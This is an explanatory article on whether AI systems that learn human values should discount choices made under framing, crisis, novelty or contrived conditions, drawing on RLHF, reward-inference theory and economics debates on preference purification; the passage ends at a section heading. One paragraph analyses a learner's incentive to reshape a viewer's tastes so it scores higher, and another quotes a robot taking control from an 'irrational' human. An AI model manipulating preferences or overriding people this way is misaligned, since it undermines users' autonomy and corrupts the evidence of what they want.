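# Should AI systems that learn human values discount choices made in unusual or contrived situations?

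## What does it mean to discount a choice?

A value learner is a system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or ratings, and then acts on the result. A simple example is a video site that picks the next clip based on a viewer's past clicks. Another is a chatbot trained on people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Any such system needs a rule for how much each choice counts, and usually they all count equally. Discounting a choice means giving it less influence on the inferred values than an ordinary choice would get or, in the extreme case, excluding it.

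People's choices can change when the options are reworded, when they are in mortal danger, when they face a technology they have never seen, or when a researcher pays them to pretend. One reason to discount such choices is that some are probably mistakes, and a system that treats them as evidence of what people want will act on those mistakes. But a choice made in a crisis may also be the only evidence of what that person wants in a crisis, and a designer who throws it out has to replace it with something else.

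### From choices to values

Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for the preferences that a person's choices imply. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), machine learning adopted this idea more or less directly. Its version, reward inference, estimates the numerical scores, or rewards, that would best explain a person's observed choices. A programmer writes a model of how someone with given values would choose, and the computer searches for the values that make the observed choices most likely.

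A system's conclusions about a person's values depend on its model of how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes people mostly do what they value can predict this person's next cigarette very well and still get the person's values wrong. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) contrasts revealed preferences with ideal ones, which people would have if they were rational and informed. Discounting a choice is an attempt to get closer to ideal preferences when only revealed ones are available.

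The best-known use of reward inference is in training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI established the standard approach in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors also worked as annotators, people who rate or compare model outputs to produce training data. They ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a single score. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored higher. The contractors preferred a model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than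 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the result follows the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not human values at large.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more and the price of a comparison by another AI model at under a cent. AI models therefore supply many of the comparisons, though companies still treat human data as a major advantage. Lambert also describes how some annotation forms let people mark how strongly they prefer an answer on an eight-point scale. Developers then reduce the mark to a win or loss before training, so a choice the annotator was torn about is recorded the same way as one they were certain about.

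### The standard choice model

To get from wins and losses to rewards, a learner needs an equation for the probability that a person picks option A over option B. The standard one is

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, which the learner is trying to estimate. Only the difference between them matters. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes one half, a large positive number comes out close to 1, and a large negative one close to 0. The rationality parameter, β (beta), sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward.

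Suppose a patient values surgery 2 points above radiation. If β is 0, she chooses at random, so she picks surgery with probability 0.5. That probability is 0.62 when β is 0.25, 0.88 when β is 1, and 0.998 when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking surgery approaches 1, which is the perfectly rational case in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020).

A learner can also use this model to infer her values from her choice. If the learner knows that the gap is 2 points but not which treatment she values more, and starts from even odds, then one choice of surgery moves the odds that she values surgery more to e^(2β) to 1. Those odds are 7.4 to 1 when β is 1, 1.6 to 1 when β is 0.25, and still even when β is 0. Lowering β for a particular choice is therefore a way to discount it, and setting β to 0 excludes it.

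The rewards and β enter the equation only as a product, so halving every β and doubling every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. Lowering every β by the same factor therefore discounts no choice relative to any other. Discounting some choices requires β to differ between choices, but in practice it is usually the same for all of them. Lambert's derivation of the reward-model equation contains no β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every comparison. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) also describe a fixed constant as typical, and propose lowering it where a comparison looks biased.

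People usually defend the equation as the choice model that adds no further assumptions when all we know about a person is how far she falls short of the best option on average. But it treats errors as random. For any β above zero, it implies that a person choosing between two options will pick the one with the higher reward more than half the time. Someone who keeps picking the option she values less, for a consistent reason, does not fit the equation, and the learner will mistake that reason for one of her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many human departures from the best choice are systematic in this way.

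### Four kinds of unusual situation

Ruth, an invented patient, has lung cancer and must choose between surgery and radiation. Her doctor tells her the odds. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. Ruth picks surgery. If the doctor had given the same odds as deaths, starting with 10 early deaths from surgery and none from radiation, she might well have picked radiation. The figures come from a real experiment. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, by Tversky and Kahneman, reports that 18% of respondents chose radiation under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording, and that experienced physicians were no less affected than clinic patients.

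The wording here is a frame, meaning a feature of how a decision is presented, such as wording, order or default, that leaves the options themselves unchanged. A framing effect occurs when changing the frame changes the choice. A consistent chooser would pick the same option under every frame considered. If Ruth switches when the wording changes, no fixed ranking of the two treatments accounts for both of her answers. An argument for discounting can start from that inconsistency, without any opinion about which treatment is good for her.

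Suppose instead that the cancer has spread and Ruth has weeks to live. A surgeon offers an operation during which 30 in 100 patients die. Ruth has turned down much smaller risks all her life, but she accepts this one within a minute. The argument from inconsistency does not apply here, because the options themselves have changed, not just their wording. The stakes are part of the options, and a person may reasonably take risks to stay alive that she would never take for money. Anyone who wants to discount her choice has to show that fear or haste damaged her judgement, and the contrast with her earlier caution does not show that.

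The surgeon might instead offer Ruth a treatment she has never encountered, such as engineered viruses that attack the tumour. Phage therapy, which uses viruses to treat infections and is not widely available in the UK, raises a similar problem in practice. *Phage therapy and the public* randomly gave each respondent one of four descriptions, including one of viruses that "kill cells" and another of viruses that "selectively treat infections". Ruth's answer to such a question might be a non-attitude, meaning that she answers without holding a view. Or it might be a constructed preference, which she forms while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. In either case, there may be no settled value behind her choice, a possibility the logistic model doesn't allow for. The model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) partly addresses this. In that model, a person's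 estimate of her own rewards can start out wrong and become more accurate with experience, so her early choices are less reliable. But the model still assumes that she has true rewards to learn.

In the final case, Ruth has not yet been diagnosed. She is healthy, and a university pays her $20 to imagine that she has lung cancer and tick a box. Her treatment does not depend on her answer, so she may not think hard about it. The problem with a contrived choice is that it may not match what she would want in the clinic. This problem of transfer would remain even if she were calm and consistent and had held her view for years.

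Actual cases mix these features. The lung-cancer experiment was itself contrived, since McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having the disease (*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, 1982). A learner that excluded every contrived choice would lose this evidence about how framing affects choices. An annotator paid to compare two chatbot answers to a moral dilemma she has never thought about is in a situation that is both contrived and novel.

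### Five things to do with a suspect choice

Suppose a learner's data includes two of Ruth's choices, surgery under the survival wording and radiation under the mortality wording. Its designer considers the survival wording normal and the mortality wording suspect. As before, the learner is given that the treatments differ by 2 points and has to infer which one scores higher.

| What the learner does with the radiation choice | Probability that Ruth values surgery more |
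|---|---|
| Counts it in full (β = 1) | 50% |
| Gives it less weight (β = 0.25) | 82% |
| Excludes it (β = 0) | 88% |
| Models the distortion and corrects for it | 72% |
| Asks again under better conditions | depends on her new answer |

The correction adds a term for the pull of the wording to the equation, so that radiation attracts choices as if its reward were higher than it is. The table sets this pull at about 1.3 points of reward, which corresponds to the shift from 18% to 44% when β is 1. That figure is a group average and may not fit Ruth. Under a correction, unlike a discount, a choice against the pull counts for more than an ordinary choice, while a choice that goes along with it counts for less. If Ruth had stuck with surgery under the mortality wording, that single choice would have moved the odds to about 19 to 1, compared with 7.4 to 1 for an ordinary choice.

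Evans and colleagues built a correction of this kind for temptation. They gave their program data on a diner who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Because the program could model people who give in when doughnuts are close, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

Most of the table depends on the designer's decision to treat the survival wording as normal. If the designer reversed that decision and kept the same arithmetic, the correction would give 72% for radiation. Ruth's two choices are the same in both calculations. To choose between the calculations, the designer needs a normative assumption about which behaviour expresses values and which is error, and that assumption can't be derived from behaviour.

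A designer could try to get round this by showing Ruth both sets of odds, giving her a night to think, and asking again. In the experiment behind *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both sets of odds leaned towards surgery, as did people who saw only survival odds, compared with people who saw only mortality odds. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* reviews a study that found a similar pattern, in which a more toxic but more effective treatment looked less desirable under negative wording than under positive or mixed wording. The fuller presentation is therefore not obviously a neutral midpoint in either case. It may still be the better question, but that needs an argument. A designer working from a finished dataset also often has no way to reach the person and ask again.

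### What is at risk on each side

A learner that counts every choice in full will learn some errors as values and then act on them. A shopping assistant that learns from the smoker will keep reordering cigarettes. The damage is greater when the learner assumes the person is more rational, which means a higher β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person picks a worse option, the likelihood of her true rewards falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If Ruth values surgery 2 points more but chooses radiation in a panic, her true values give that choice a probability of 12% at β = 1 and about 0.25% at β = 3. On this analysis, a low β is the cautious setting because it limits the harm from bad choices. If the learner starts with no leaning either way, a low β is also sound for a person who never errs.

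The opposite danger is deleting values because they look odd to the designer. In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Evans described someone who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a last-minute invitation to a party. He asked whether this is a bias or the value of living for the moment. A designer who treats it as weakness of will is making a judgement about how to live, which will apply to everyone whose data the system uses. This is worse when the stakes are higher. A patient who dies after refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds has made a rare, extreme choice that baffles many outsiders, and a filter for suspicious choices could easily remove it.

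Filtering can change collective verdicts too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from human-feedback data, and the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The flips alone do not establish that the new verdicts are right. A learner that discounts a choice also has to rely on other information in its place. If the operation that Ruth accepted in mortal danger is the only evidence of what she would risk to stay alive, a learner that sets it aside falls back on whatever its designer assumed at the start, or on what other patients chose.

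## What could justify calling a choice an error?

Ruth chose surgery when she heard the odds as survival rates, and radiation when she heard them as death rates. To call one of those choices an error, a designer has to know what she values and how she gets from her values to a choice. The designer can't observe either and has to infer both from her choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine whether a choice was an error. They also argued that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour, doesn't solve this problem.

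### One pattern of behaviour, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which covers everything that turns those scores into behaviour, including her reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy π, a complete list of what she would do in each situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner knows π and wants R. This is a bit like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and wanting the first one.

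Ruth's policy is to choose surgery after the survival wording and radiation after the mortality wording. At least five combinations of rewards and planner produce it.

| Reading of Ruth | Her rewards | How she chooses | Which choice was an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for surgery after the survival wording, 1 for radiation after the mortality wording, 0 otherwise | Takes the highest reward | Neither |
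| Anti-rational | The same numbers with a minus sign | Takes the lowest reward | Both |
| No values | 0 for everything | Reacts to the wording by reflex | Neither |
| Swayed by talk of death | Surgery higher under both wordings | Takes the highest reward unless the mortality wording overrides it | Radiation |
| Swayed by talk of survival | Radiation higher under both wordings | Takes the highest reward unless the survival wording overrides it | Surgery |

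The top three rows come from recipes that work for any behaviour. One models a person as rational by giving 1 point to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Another models her as anti-rational by putting a minus sign in front of those rewards and having the planner look for the lowest score instead of the highest, so the two reversals cancel. The third models her as having no values, using a planner that ignores rewards and outputs her behaviour. That planner would work equally well with any rewards, so Ruth's choices are compatible with her valuing anything at all.

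Watching Ruth for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes complete information about what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a system could do as a result. Regret is the gap between the best result a system could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. If a system can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret for some reward function will be at least half the largest possible.

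The same ambiguity appears in ordinary statistical models. The logistic equation, with β set to 1 and a term added for the effect of each wording, can fit the rise from 18% to 44% choosing radiation in the lung-cancer experiment in several ways. If the survival wording has no effect, surgery is worth 1.5 points more than radiation on average, and the mortality wording shifts people 1.3 points towards radiation. If the mortality wording has no effect, surgery is worth only 0.2 points more, and the survival wording shifts people 1.3 points towards surgery. The percentages even fit a population that values radiation 2 points more than surgery, if the survival wording shifts people 3.5 points towards surgery and the mortality wording shifts them 2.2 points the same way.

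### Why simplicity doesn't help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists usually choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out in full (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Running the planner on the rewards reproduces Ruth's behaviour, so any explanation must contain enough information to do this and can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The rational, anti-rational and valueless readings all come close to this minimum, because each is a description of what Ruth does plus a few lines of code, such as instructions to score that action 1 and pick the action with the highest score.

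A sensible account of Ruth would probably take more code, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects her and when. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts what people are willing to pay. In one experiment the number came from the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone who treats this as a bias has to say how large it is for each product and each person. The behaviour alone isn't enough to work that out, because it depends on a judgement about what the person should have paid, and people differ in such judgements. American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people disagree about the rational answer to well-known puzzles about gambling.

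This part of the case is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character long. A harder problem is that reversing both a person's goals and how she acts on them barely lengthens the explanation. Suppose "Ruth wants to live, and mostly acts on it" is a fairly short explanation. Then "Ruth wants to die, and mostly does the opposite of what she wants" is only a couple of minus signs longer. A preference for short explanations can't separate the two, and a learner that picks the wrong one will work against her in everything. The problem remains if the measure also counts how long the program takes to run.

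A learner that adopted any of the three simple readings would have no reason to discount some of Ruth's choices more than others, because under each reading either none of her choices are errors or all of them are.

The learner therefore needs a normative assumption, either about which rewards are likely or about what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge what others want all the time and often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

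The logistic equation already contains an assumption about how choices relate to values. Reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves its predictions unchanged, so only the convention that β can't be negative rules out the reading in which people tend to choose what they value less. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people usually choose the option they value more. Discounting Ruth's radiation choice requires a much more specific assumption, and each of the obvious candidates has problems.

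### Candidates for the missing assumption

The least demanding standard for calling a choice an error is consistency across settings. But Ruth's switch doesn't show which of her choices was the mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which students put a money value on a coffee mug. Students who chose between the mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug, and then said at what prices they would sell it, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money. Infante and colleagues accept that the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

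Information is more useful, because it can show which choice was wrong. Some energy companies sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues call this a mistake, since it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out a more general test that the economist Douglas Bernheim proposed. A choice is a mistake if the person understood her options in a way that conflicted with the information she had, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Whether Ruth's choice of radiation was a mistake by this test depends partly on whether she realised that 10 deaths in 100 and 90 survivors in 100 are the same fact. If she did, and still felt differently about surgery under the two descriptions, she had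 no false belief to correct.

Asking what Ruth would choose if she knew everything goes too far. In Thoma's example, someone who knew every publicly available fact might have no desire left to read or learn, but that wouldn't show that reading is a waste of time for the ignorant person she is now.

In daily life, the standard people use most for calling a choice an error is calm reflection. Armstrong tests this standard by asking whether drunken behaviour reveals a person's true values. Suppose a man tells his father he loves him only after four beers. The alcohol may have damaged his judgement so that he says things he doesn't mean, or he may mean it all the time and normally be too embarrassed to say it. Both explanations fit everything he does, drunk and sober, so his behaviour can't settle which state is the distorted one. A designer who discounts whatever people do when drunk has assumed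 that restraint expresses values and impulse doesn't. That seems right for someone who picks a fight and is horrified in the morning, but wrong for the son. Some drunken errors don't raise this question, because they come from false beliefs, as when a man misreads the prices on a menu.

Reflection can also resolve a conflict between choices without showing that the resolution is correct. The statistician Leonard Savage faced two choices between gambles. In the first, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. So he redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets and saw that only 11 of the tickets mattered in each choice. Both choices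 depended on whether he would swap a sure $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and wrote that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues reply that Savage answered a third question and chose to trust that answer over the other two. There was nothing wrong with that, but someone else could reflect just as carefully, keep the second answer and give up the first. Experimenters have tested whether people revise their choices after this kind of reflection, but a revision alone doesn't show that the new choice is right.

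A designer could leave the judgement to the person and count a choice as an error if she later says it was one. But a month after treatment, Ruth knows how it turned out, and she may regret a good decision because she was unlucky. The learner may also have influenced what she now thinks, and Armstrong and Mindermann work out its incentive to do so. Suppose a video site can give a viewer at most 10 points by his present values. It could instead hook him on clips that are worth 5 points by those values and 1,000 by the values he would then have. If the site assigns even a 1% probability to his new tastes being his true values, the expected score for hooking him is about 15, more than the 10 points from serving his present values. The viewer will then endorse the clips, but his endorsement is poor evidence because the site produced it.

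The last candidate is the person's mental model, the way she represents her situation while she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate it with a poker example. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her with only one possible hand. He is unlikely to have it, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both desires, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

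Looking at her reasoning would separate them. She wants the money if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above half, and she wants Bob to win if she estimates them from his behaviour and calls when they are below half. Behaviour alone can't show this. Similar evidence would help with Ruth, if someone could see whether she understood the odds or just recoiled from the word "deaths". But brain activity isn't labelled with terms such as "chance of winning", so an observer has to decide what each pattern represents and which kinds of processing count as reasoning or interference. If Ruth did recoil, the designer still has to decide whether her dread of dying in surgery is a bias or one of the things she cares about.

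### The dispute over purified preferences

Economists have argued about the same problem since at least 2003, when Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made their case for "libertarian paternalism", in which planners steer people towards better choices without removing any options. In their example, a cafeteria director knows that customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter, and she has to decide whether to put fruit or cake there. Sunstein and Thaler wanted her to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement. Since the customers' choices change with the display, Sunstein and Thaler appealed to what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

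Preference purification means reconstructing what a person would have chosen without reasoning errors and treating that as her true preference. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a mathematical version for doctors. In their version, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about medical gambles contradict each other. The doctor fits a model that includes the patient's aversion to losses and her tendency to over- or underweight probabilities. He then resets those two features to the values they would have under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and uses the result to choose the treatment. A value learner that models a bias and removes it does much the same thing.

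Infante and colleagues object that this only makes sense if the patient has a consistent set of preferences to recover. They say purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they find no support for that agent in psychology. If a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is, psychologists explain both choices by what caught his attention. Calling one of the choices correct adds nothing to that explanation. Some economists identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues answer that slow thinking evolved later, to support the fast kind, and that there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of consistent preferences on its own.

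Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe without limitations, as SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts, together with everything he cares about, might still not determine which is better. If he then takes whichever is at the front because he feels drawn to it, Infante and colleagues can find no principle of reasoning that he has broken. If someone insists that a rational person must have a fixed ranking anyway, SuperReasoner can invent one, but the cafeteria director would learn nothing about Joe from it.

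Their criticism of the medical method is more direct. The method treats people who answer the gambles as Savage first did as if they had misjudged the probabilities. Yet the experimenter has just told them that the probability of an outcome is 1%, and they would presumably say 1% if asked. A model with distorted probabilities can predict their choices well without describing how they reason. A value learner therefore can't conclude that a person made a mistake just because adding a bias term improves its predictions.

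Infante and colleagues accept some corrections, such as the one for energy tariffs, where the options can be ranked objectively by price. They also accept what they call regularisation, in which a doctor makes a patient's answers consistent because she has to decide something, so long as she doesn't claim to have found the patient's true preferences. But they reject the step from "Joe's choices depend on the display" to "Joe made a mistake". Their argument is convincing for cake and fruit, where both options appeal to Joe for reasons he understands, but weaker when one of the choices depends on a plain misunderstanding.

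### Does Joe's regret settle it?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification as a way to measure welfare, replied that it doesn't need an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These facts about the ordinary Joe are enough to conclude that fruit serves him better. Hausman also suggested that economists could find out what people prefer by presenting the options without bias.

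Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, responded by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in a mirror, but he regrets having to eat fruit when he is in the cafeteria without enough money for cake. An economist might ask Joe which of these moments shows his true self, but his answer could depend on where he is when asked. As for unbiased presentation, people sometimes choose one option over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected, and neither way of asking is obviously biased.

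This reply works because, in Infante and colleagues' version of the story, Joe changes his mind about which choices he endorses as well as about what to eat. The smoker in the earlier example, by contrast, wishes to quit even while he is smoking. If someone holds the same view of his habit in every setting, even when he gives in to it, a learner doesn't have to choose between conflicting judgements as it would with Joe, and it has much better grounds for discounting the cigarettes. Discounting them still requires the normative assumption that his stable judgement about his habit counts for more than the habit, but he would probably accept that assumption himself.

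Infante and colleagues conclude that there is no general reason to expect people to have true preferences that stay fixed across contexts. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) describes a stronger version of the criticism, on which true preferences are themselves sometimes context-dependent. Hausman has since moved some way towards the critics. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, he objects that Thaler and Sunstein can't use purified preferences as their standard of correctness, because behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking to purify. He had never thought that satisfying preferences makes a life go well. For him, preferences are evidence about a person's welfare, and the evidence is weaker when bias has distorted them.

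### Coherence without an inner agent

Purification can also be defined without assuming that Joe has an inner reasoner. On this version, his purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were made coherent with as few changes as possible. Philosophers call this kind of coherence structural rationality. It depends on how a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences relate to each other, not on how he came to have them. So the lack of psychological evidence for an inner reasoner is not an objection to this version.

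Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he has to choose fruit to do so, and believes that the choice is up to him. If he is structurally rational, he will also intend to choose fruit. If he intends to choose cake instead, he could fix the inconsistency with a single change, by intending to choose fruit. The problem is that he could fix it just as well with a different single change, by giving up his intention to stay healthy.

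A defender of purification might break the tie with general knowledge about human welfare, such as the fact that health is usually good for people. That is reasonable evidence, and it needn't override a considered and coherent preference for cake, but it doesn't come from Joe. If there is only one small repair, the designer can say that she has only tidied up his own views, but if there are two and she picks the healthy one, she has added a view of her own, which Joe might reject.

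Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that this situation is common. She grants that rational people should have consistent and complete preferences, and asks what follows for someone who doesn't. For example, a person choosing between three equally priced flats might prefer whichever flat is better in more respects.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
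| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Suppose a woman choosing a flat prefers flat D to flat C because it is bigger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is bigger and closer to nature. But she prefers C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Her preferences are circular, so at least one of them has to change. If she has never settled how much a short commute is worth compared with a large flat, nothing about her determines which one. According to Thoma, it is a fallacy to conclude that an economist can measure a precise ranking just because she ought to have one.

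An economist who does so anyway will sometimes "correct" choices that were never against the person's interests. Thoma also suspects that the corrections will lean in particular directions. She notes that writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and that the mathematical method for doctors imposes a neutral attitude to risk. Both may be good policies, but she objects that the people who apply them present the results as the chooser's own values.

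### Correcting means but not ends

Thoma's earlier paper makes the most useful proposal for a value learner. It starts from a dilemma about what true preferences are. If they are mental states people already have, everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would prefer in ideal conditions, it isn't clear why a real person should care about them.

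Thoma avoids this problem by looking beneath preferences, to what people want from the things they choose. Ruth wants to live longer, to avoid pain and perhaps to avoid dying on an operating table. She forms a preference between treatments by weighing those desires, often on the spot. If she misunderstood which treatment would give her what she wants, her choice can be a mistake by her own standards, and a learner may discount it. If she understood the options and still chose differently on different days, each choice may be an acceptable way of balancing desires that are too vague to produce one ranking. The learner should then leave the two treatments unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's method does, because it ranks one option above another only when the person's choices do so without conflict.

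On this position, the designer may overrule Ruth about means but not about ends. The line is hard to draw in practice. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion may be wrong about the medical risks, or may care more about a religious duty than about survival, and a learner that sees only the refusal can't tell which. Thoma herself questions the distinction. Many people think others should respect their decisions even when those decisions rest on a mistake about what is good for them, and it isn't obvious why that respect should stop when the mistake is about how to get it.

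A more general argument comes from Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022). In *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* they compare the main approaches by means of four axioms:

- Normative individualism: roughly, a person's welfare depends on her own preferences.
- Behavioural context-independence: her choices don't change with the context.
- Normative context-independence: the preferences that count towards her welfare don't change with the context.
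- Consumer sovereignty: roughly, what she chooses is what counts.

When choices change with the context, economists need some way to infer welfare from behaviour. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find that the approaches differ mainly in whether they rely on normative context-independence or on consumer sovereignty. Purification needs normative context-independence, which is hard to justify when behaviour varies with the context. They conclude that there might be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones.

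The word "general" limits Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's conclusion, so an economist may still have good reasons to correct a particular choice, as with the energy tariffs. The conclusion counts against a designer who wants one rule for correcting every inconsistency in a dataset. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also allows corrections, as long as someone supplies the assumption behind them.

### The charge of paternalism

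A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate acts for the child's good but against her wishes. Infante and colleagues use this case to explain why economists like to talk about mistakes. The child isn't making a mistake, because she wants the chocolate and would enjoy it. But if a planner can describe an adult's choice as a mistake, overruling it looks like helping the adult do what he wanted all along. If that description is wrong, the planner is overriding the adult's wishes, as the parent does the child's, without admitting it.

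Economists can deflect this charge by separating measurement from policy. Hausman, for example, accepted purification as a tool for measuring welfare but had serious reservations about nudges. A value learner cannot separate the two, because it acts on whatever it infers. If a shopping assistant classifies Joe's cake purchases as errors, it stops buying him cake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the extreme case, in which a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human".

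Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguished rational persuasion, which leaves a person in control of her own evaluations, from shaping her choices by exploiting flaws in how she decides, which may not. A system can tell Ruth that 10 deaths in 100 means 90 survivors, and ask whether that changes anything. If she says it does, the system can discount her earlier choice on her own authority. If she says she understood the numbers and still wants radiation, the system loses its best reason for calling the choice an error. She has no chance to say this if the system reweights her choices without telling her.

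## Are framing effects mistakes?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people like Ruth stand by both answers once they see the conflict. They still disagree with economists and philosophers about whether standing by both makes sense.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme whose result was certain and one that was a gamble. One group read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another read them in terms of deaths.

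| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Both groups had the same options, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. In the logistic equation with β set to 1, the change in wording shifts people 2.2 points towards the gamble. The equivalent shift in the lung-cancer experiment was 1.3 points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

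They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life makes less difference than the one before. Suppose the felt value of saving or losing some number of lives is the square root of that number. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. When people think in terms of losses, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of 16.3, so the gamble looks better. In the full theory, people also give too much or too little weight to some probabilities.

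Later researchers have found the effect repeatedly, though it is usually smaller. Anton Kühberger (1998) found a small to moderate average effect in a meta-analysis of 136 papers covering many kinds of framing problem. In the Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) gave a version of the disease problem to more than 6,000 people. Choices under the two wordings differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original difference. The difference would be about that size if 63% of people chose the certain programme under one wording and 37% under the other.

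More recent work has looked at what the descriptions leave out. In the original problem, the certain programme mentions only the 200 survivors in one version and only the 400 deaths in the other. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, traced part of the effect to mismatches like this one. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 people who resembled the US population, 477 of whom chose between fully described options. People still responded to the frame when the descriptions included both the survivors and the deaths.

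### The case for error

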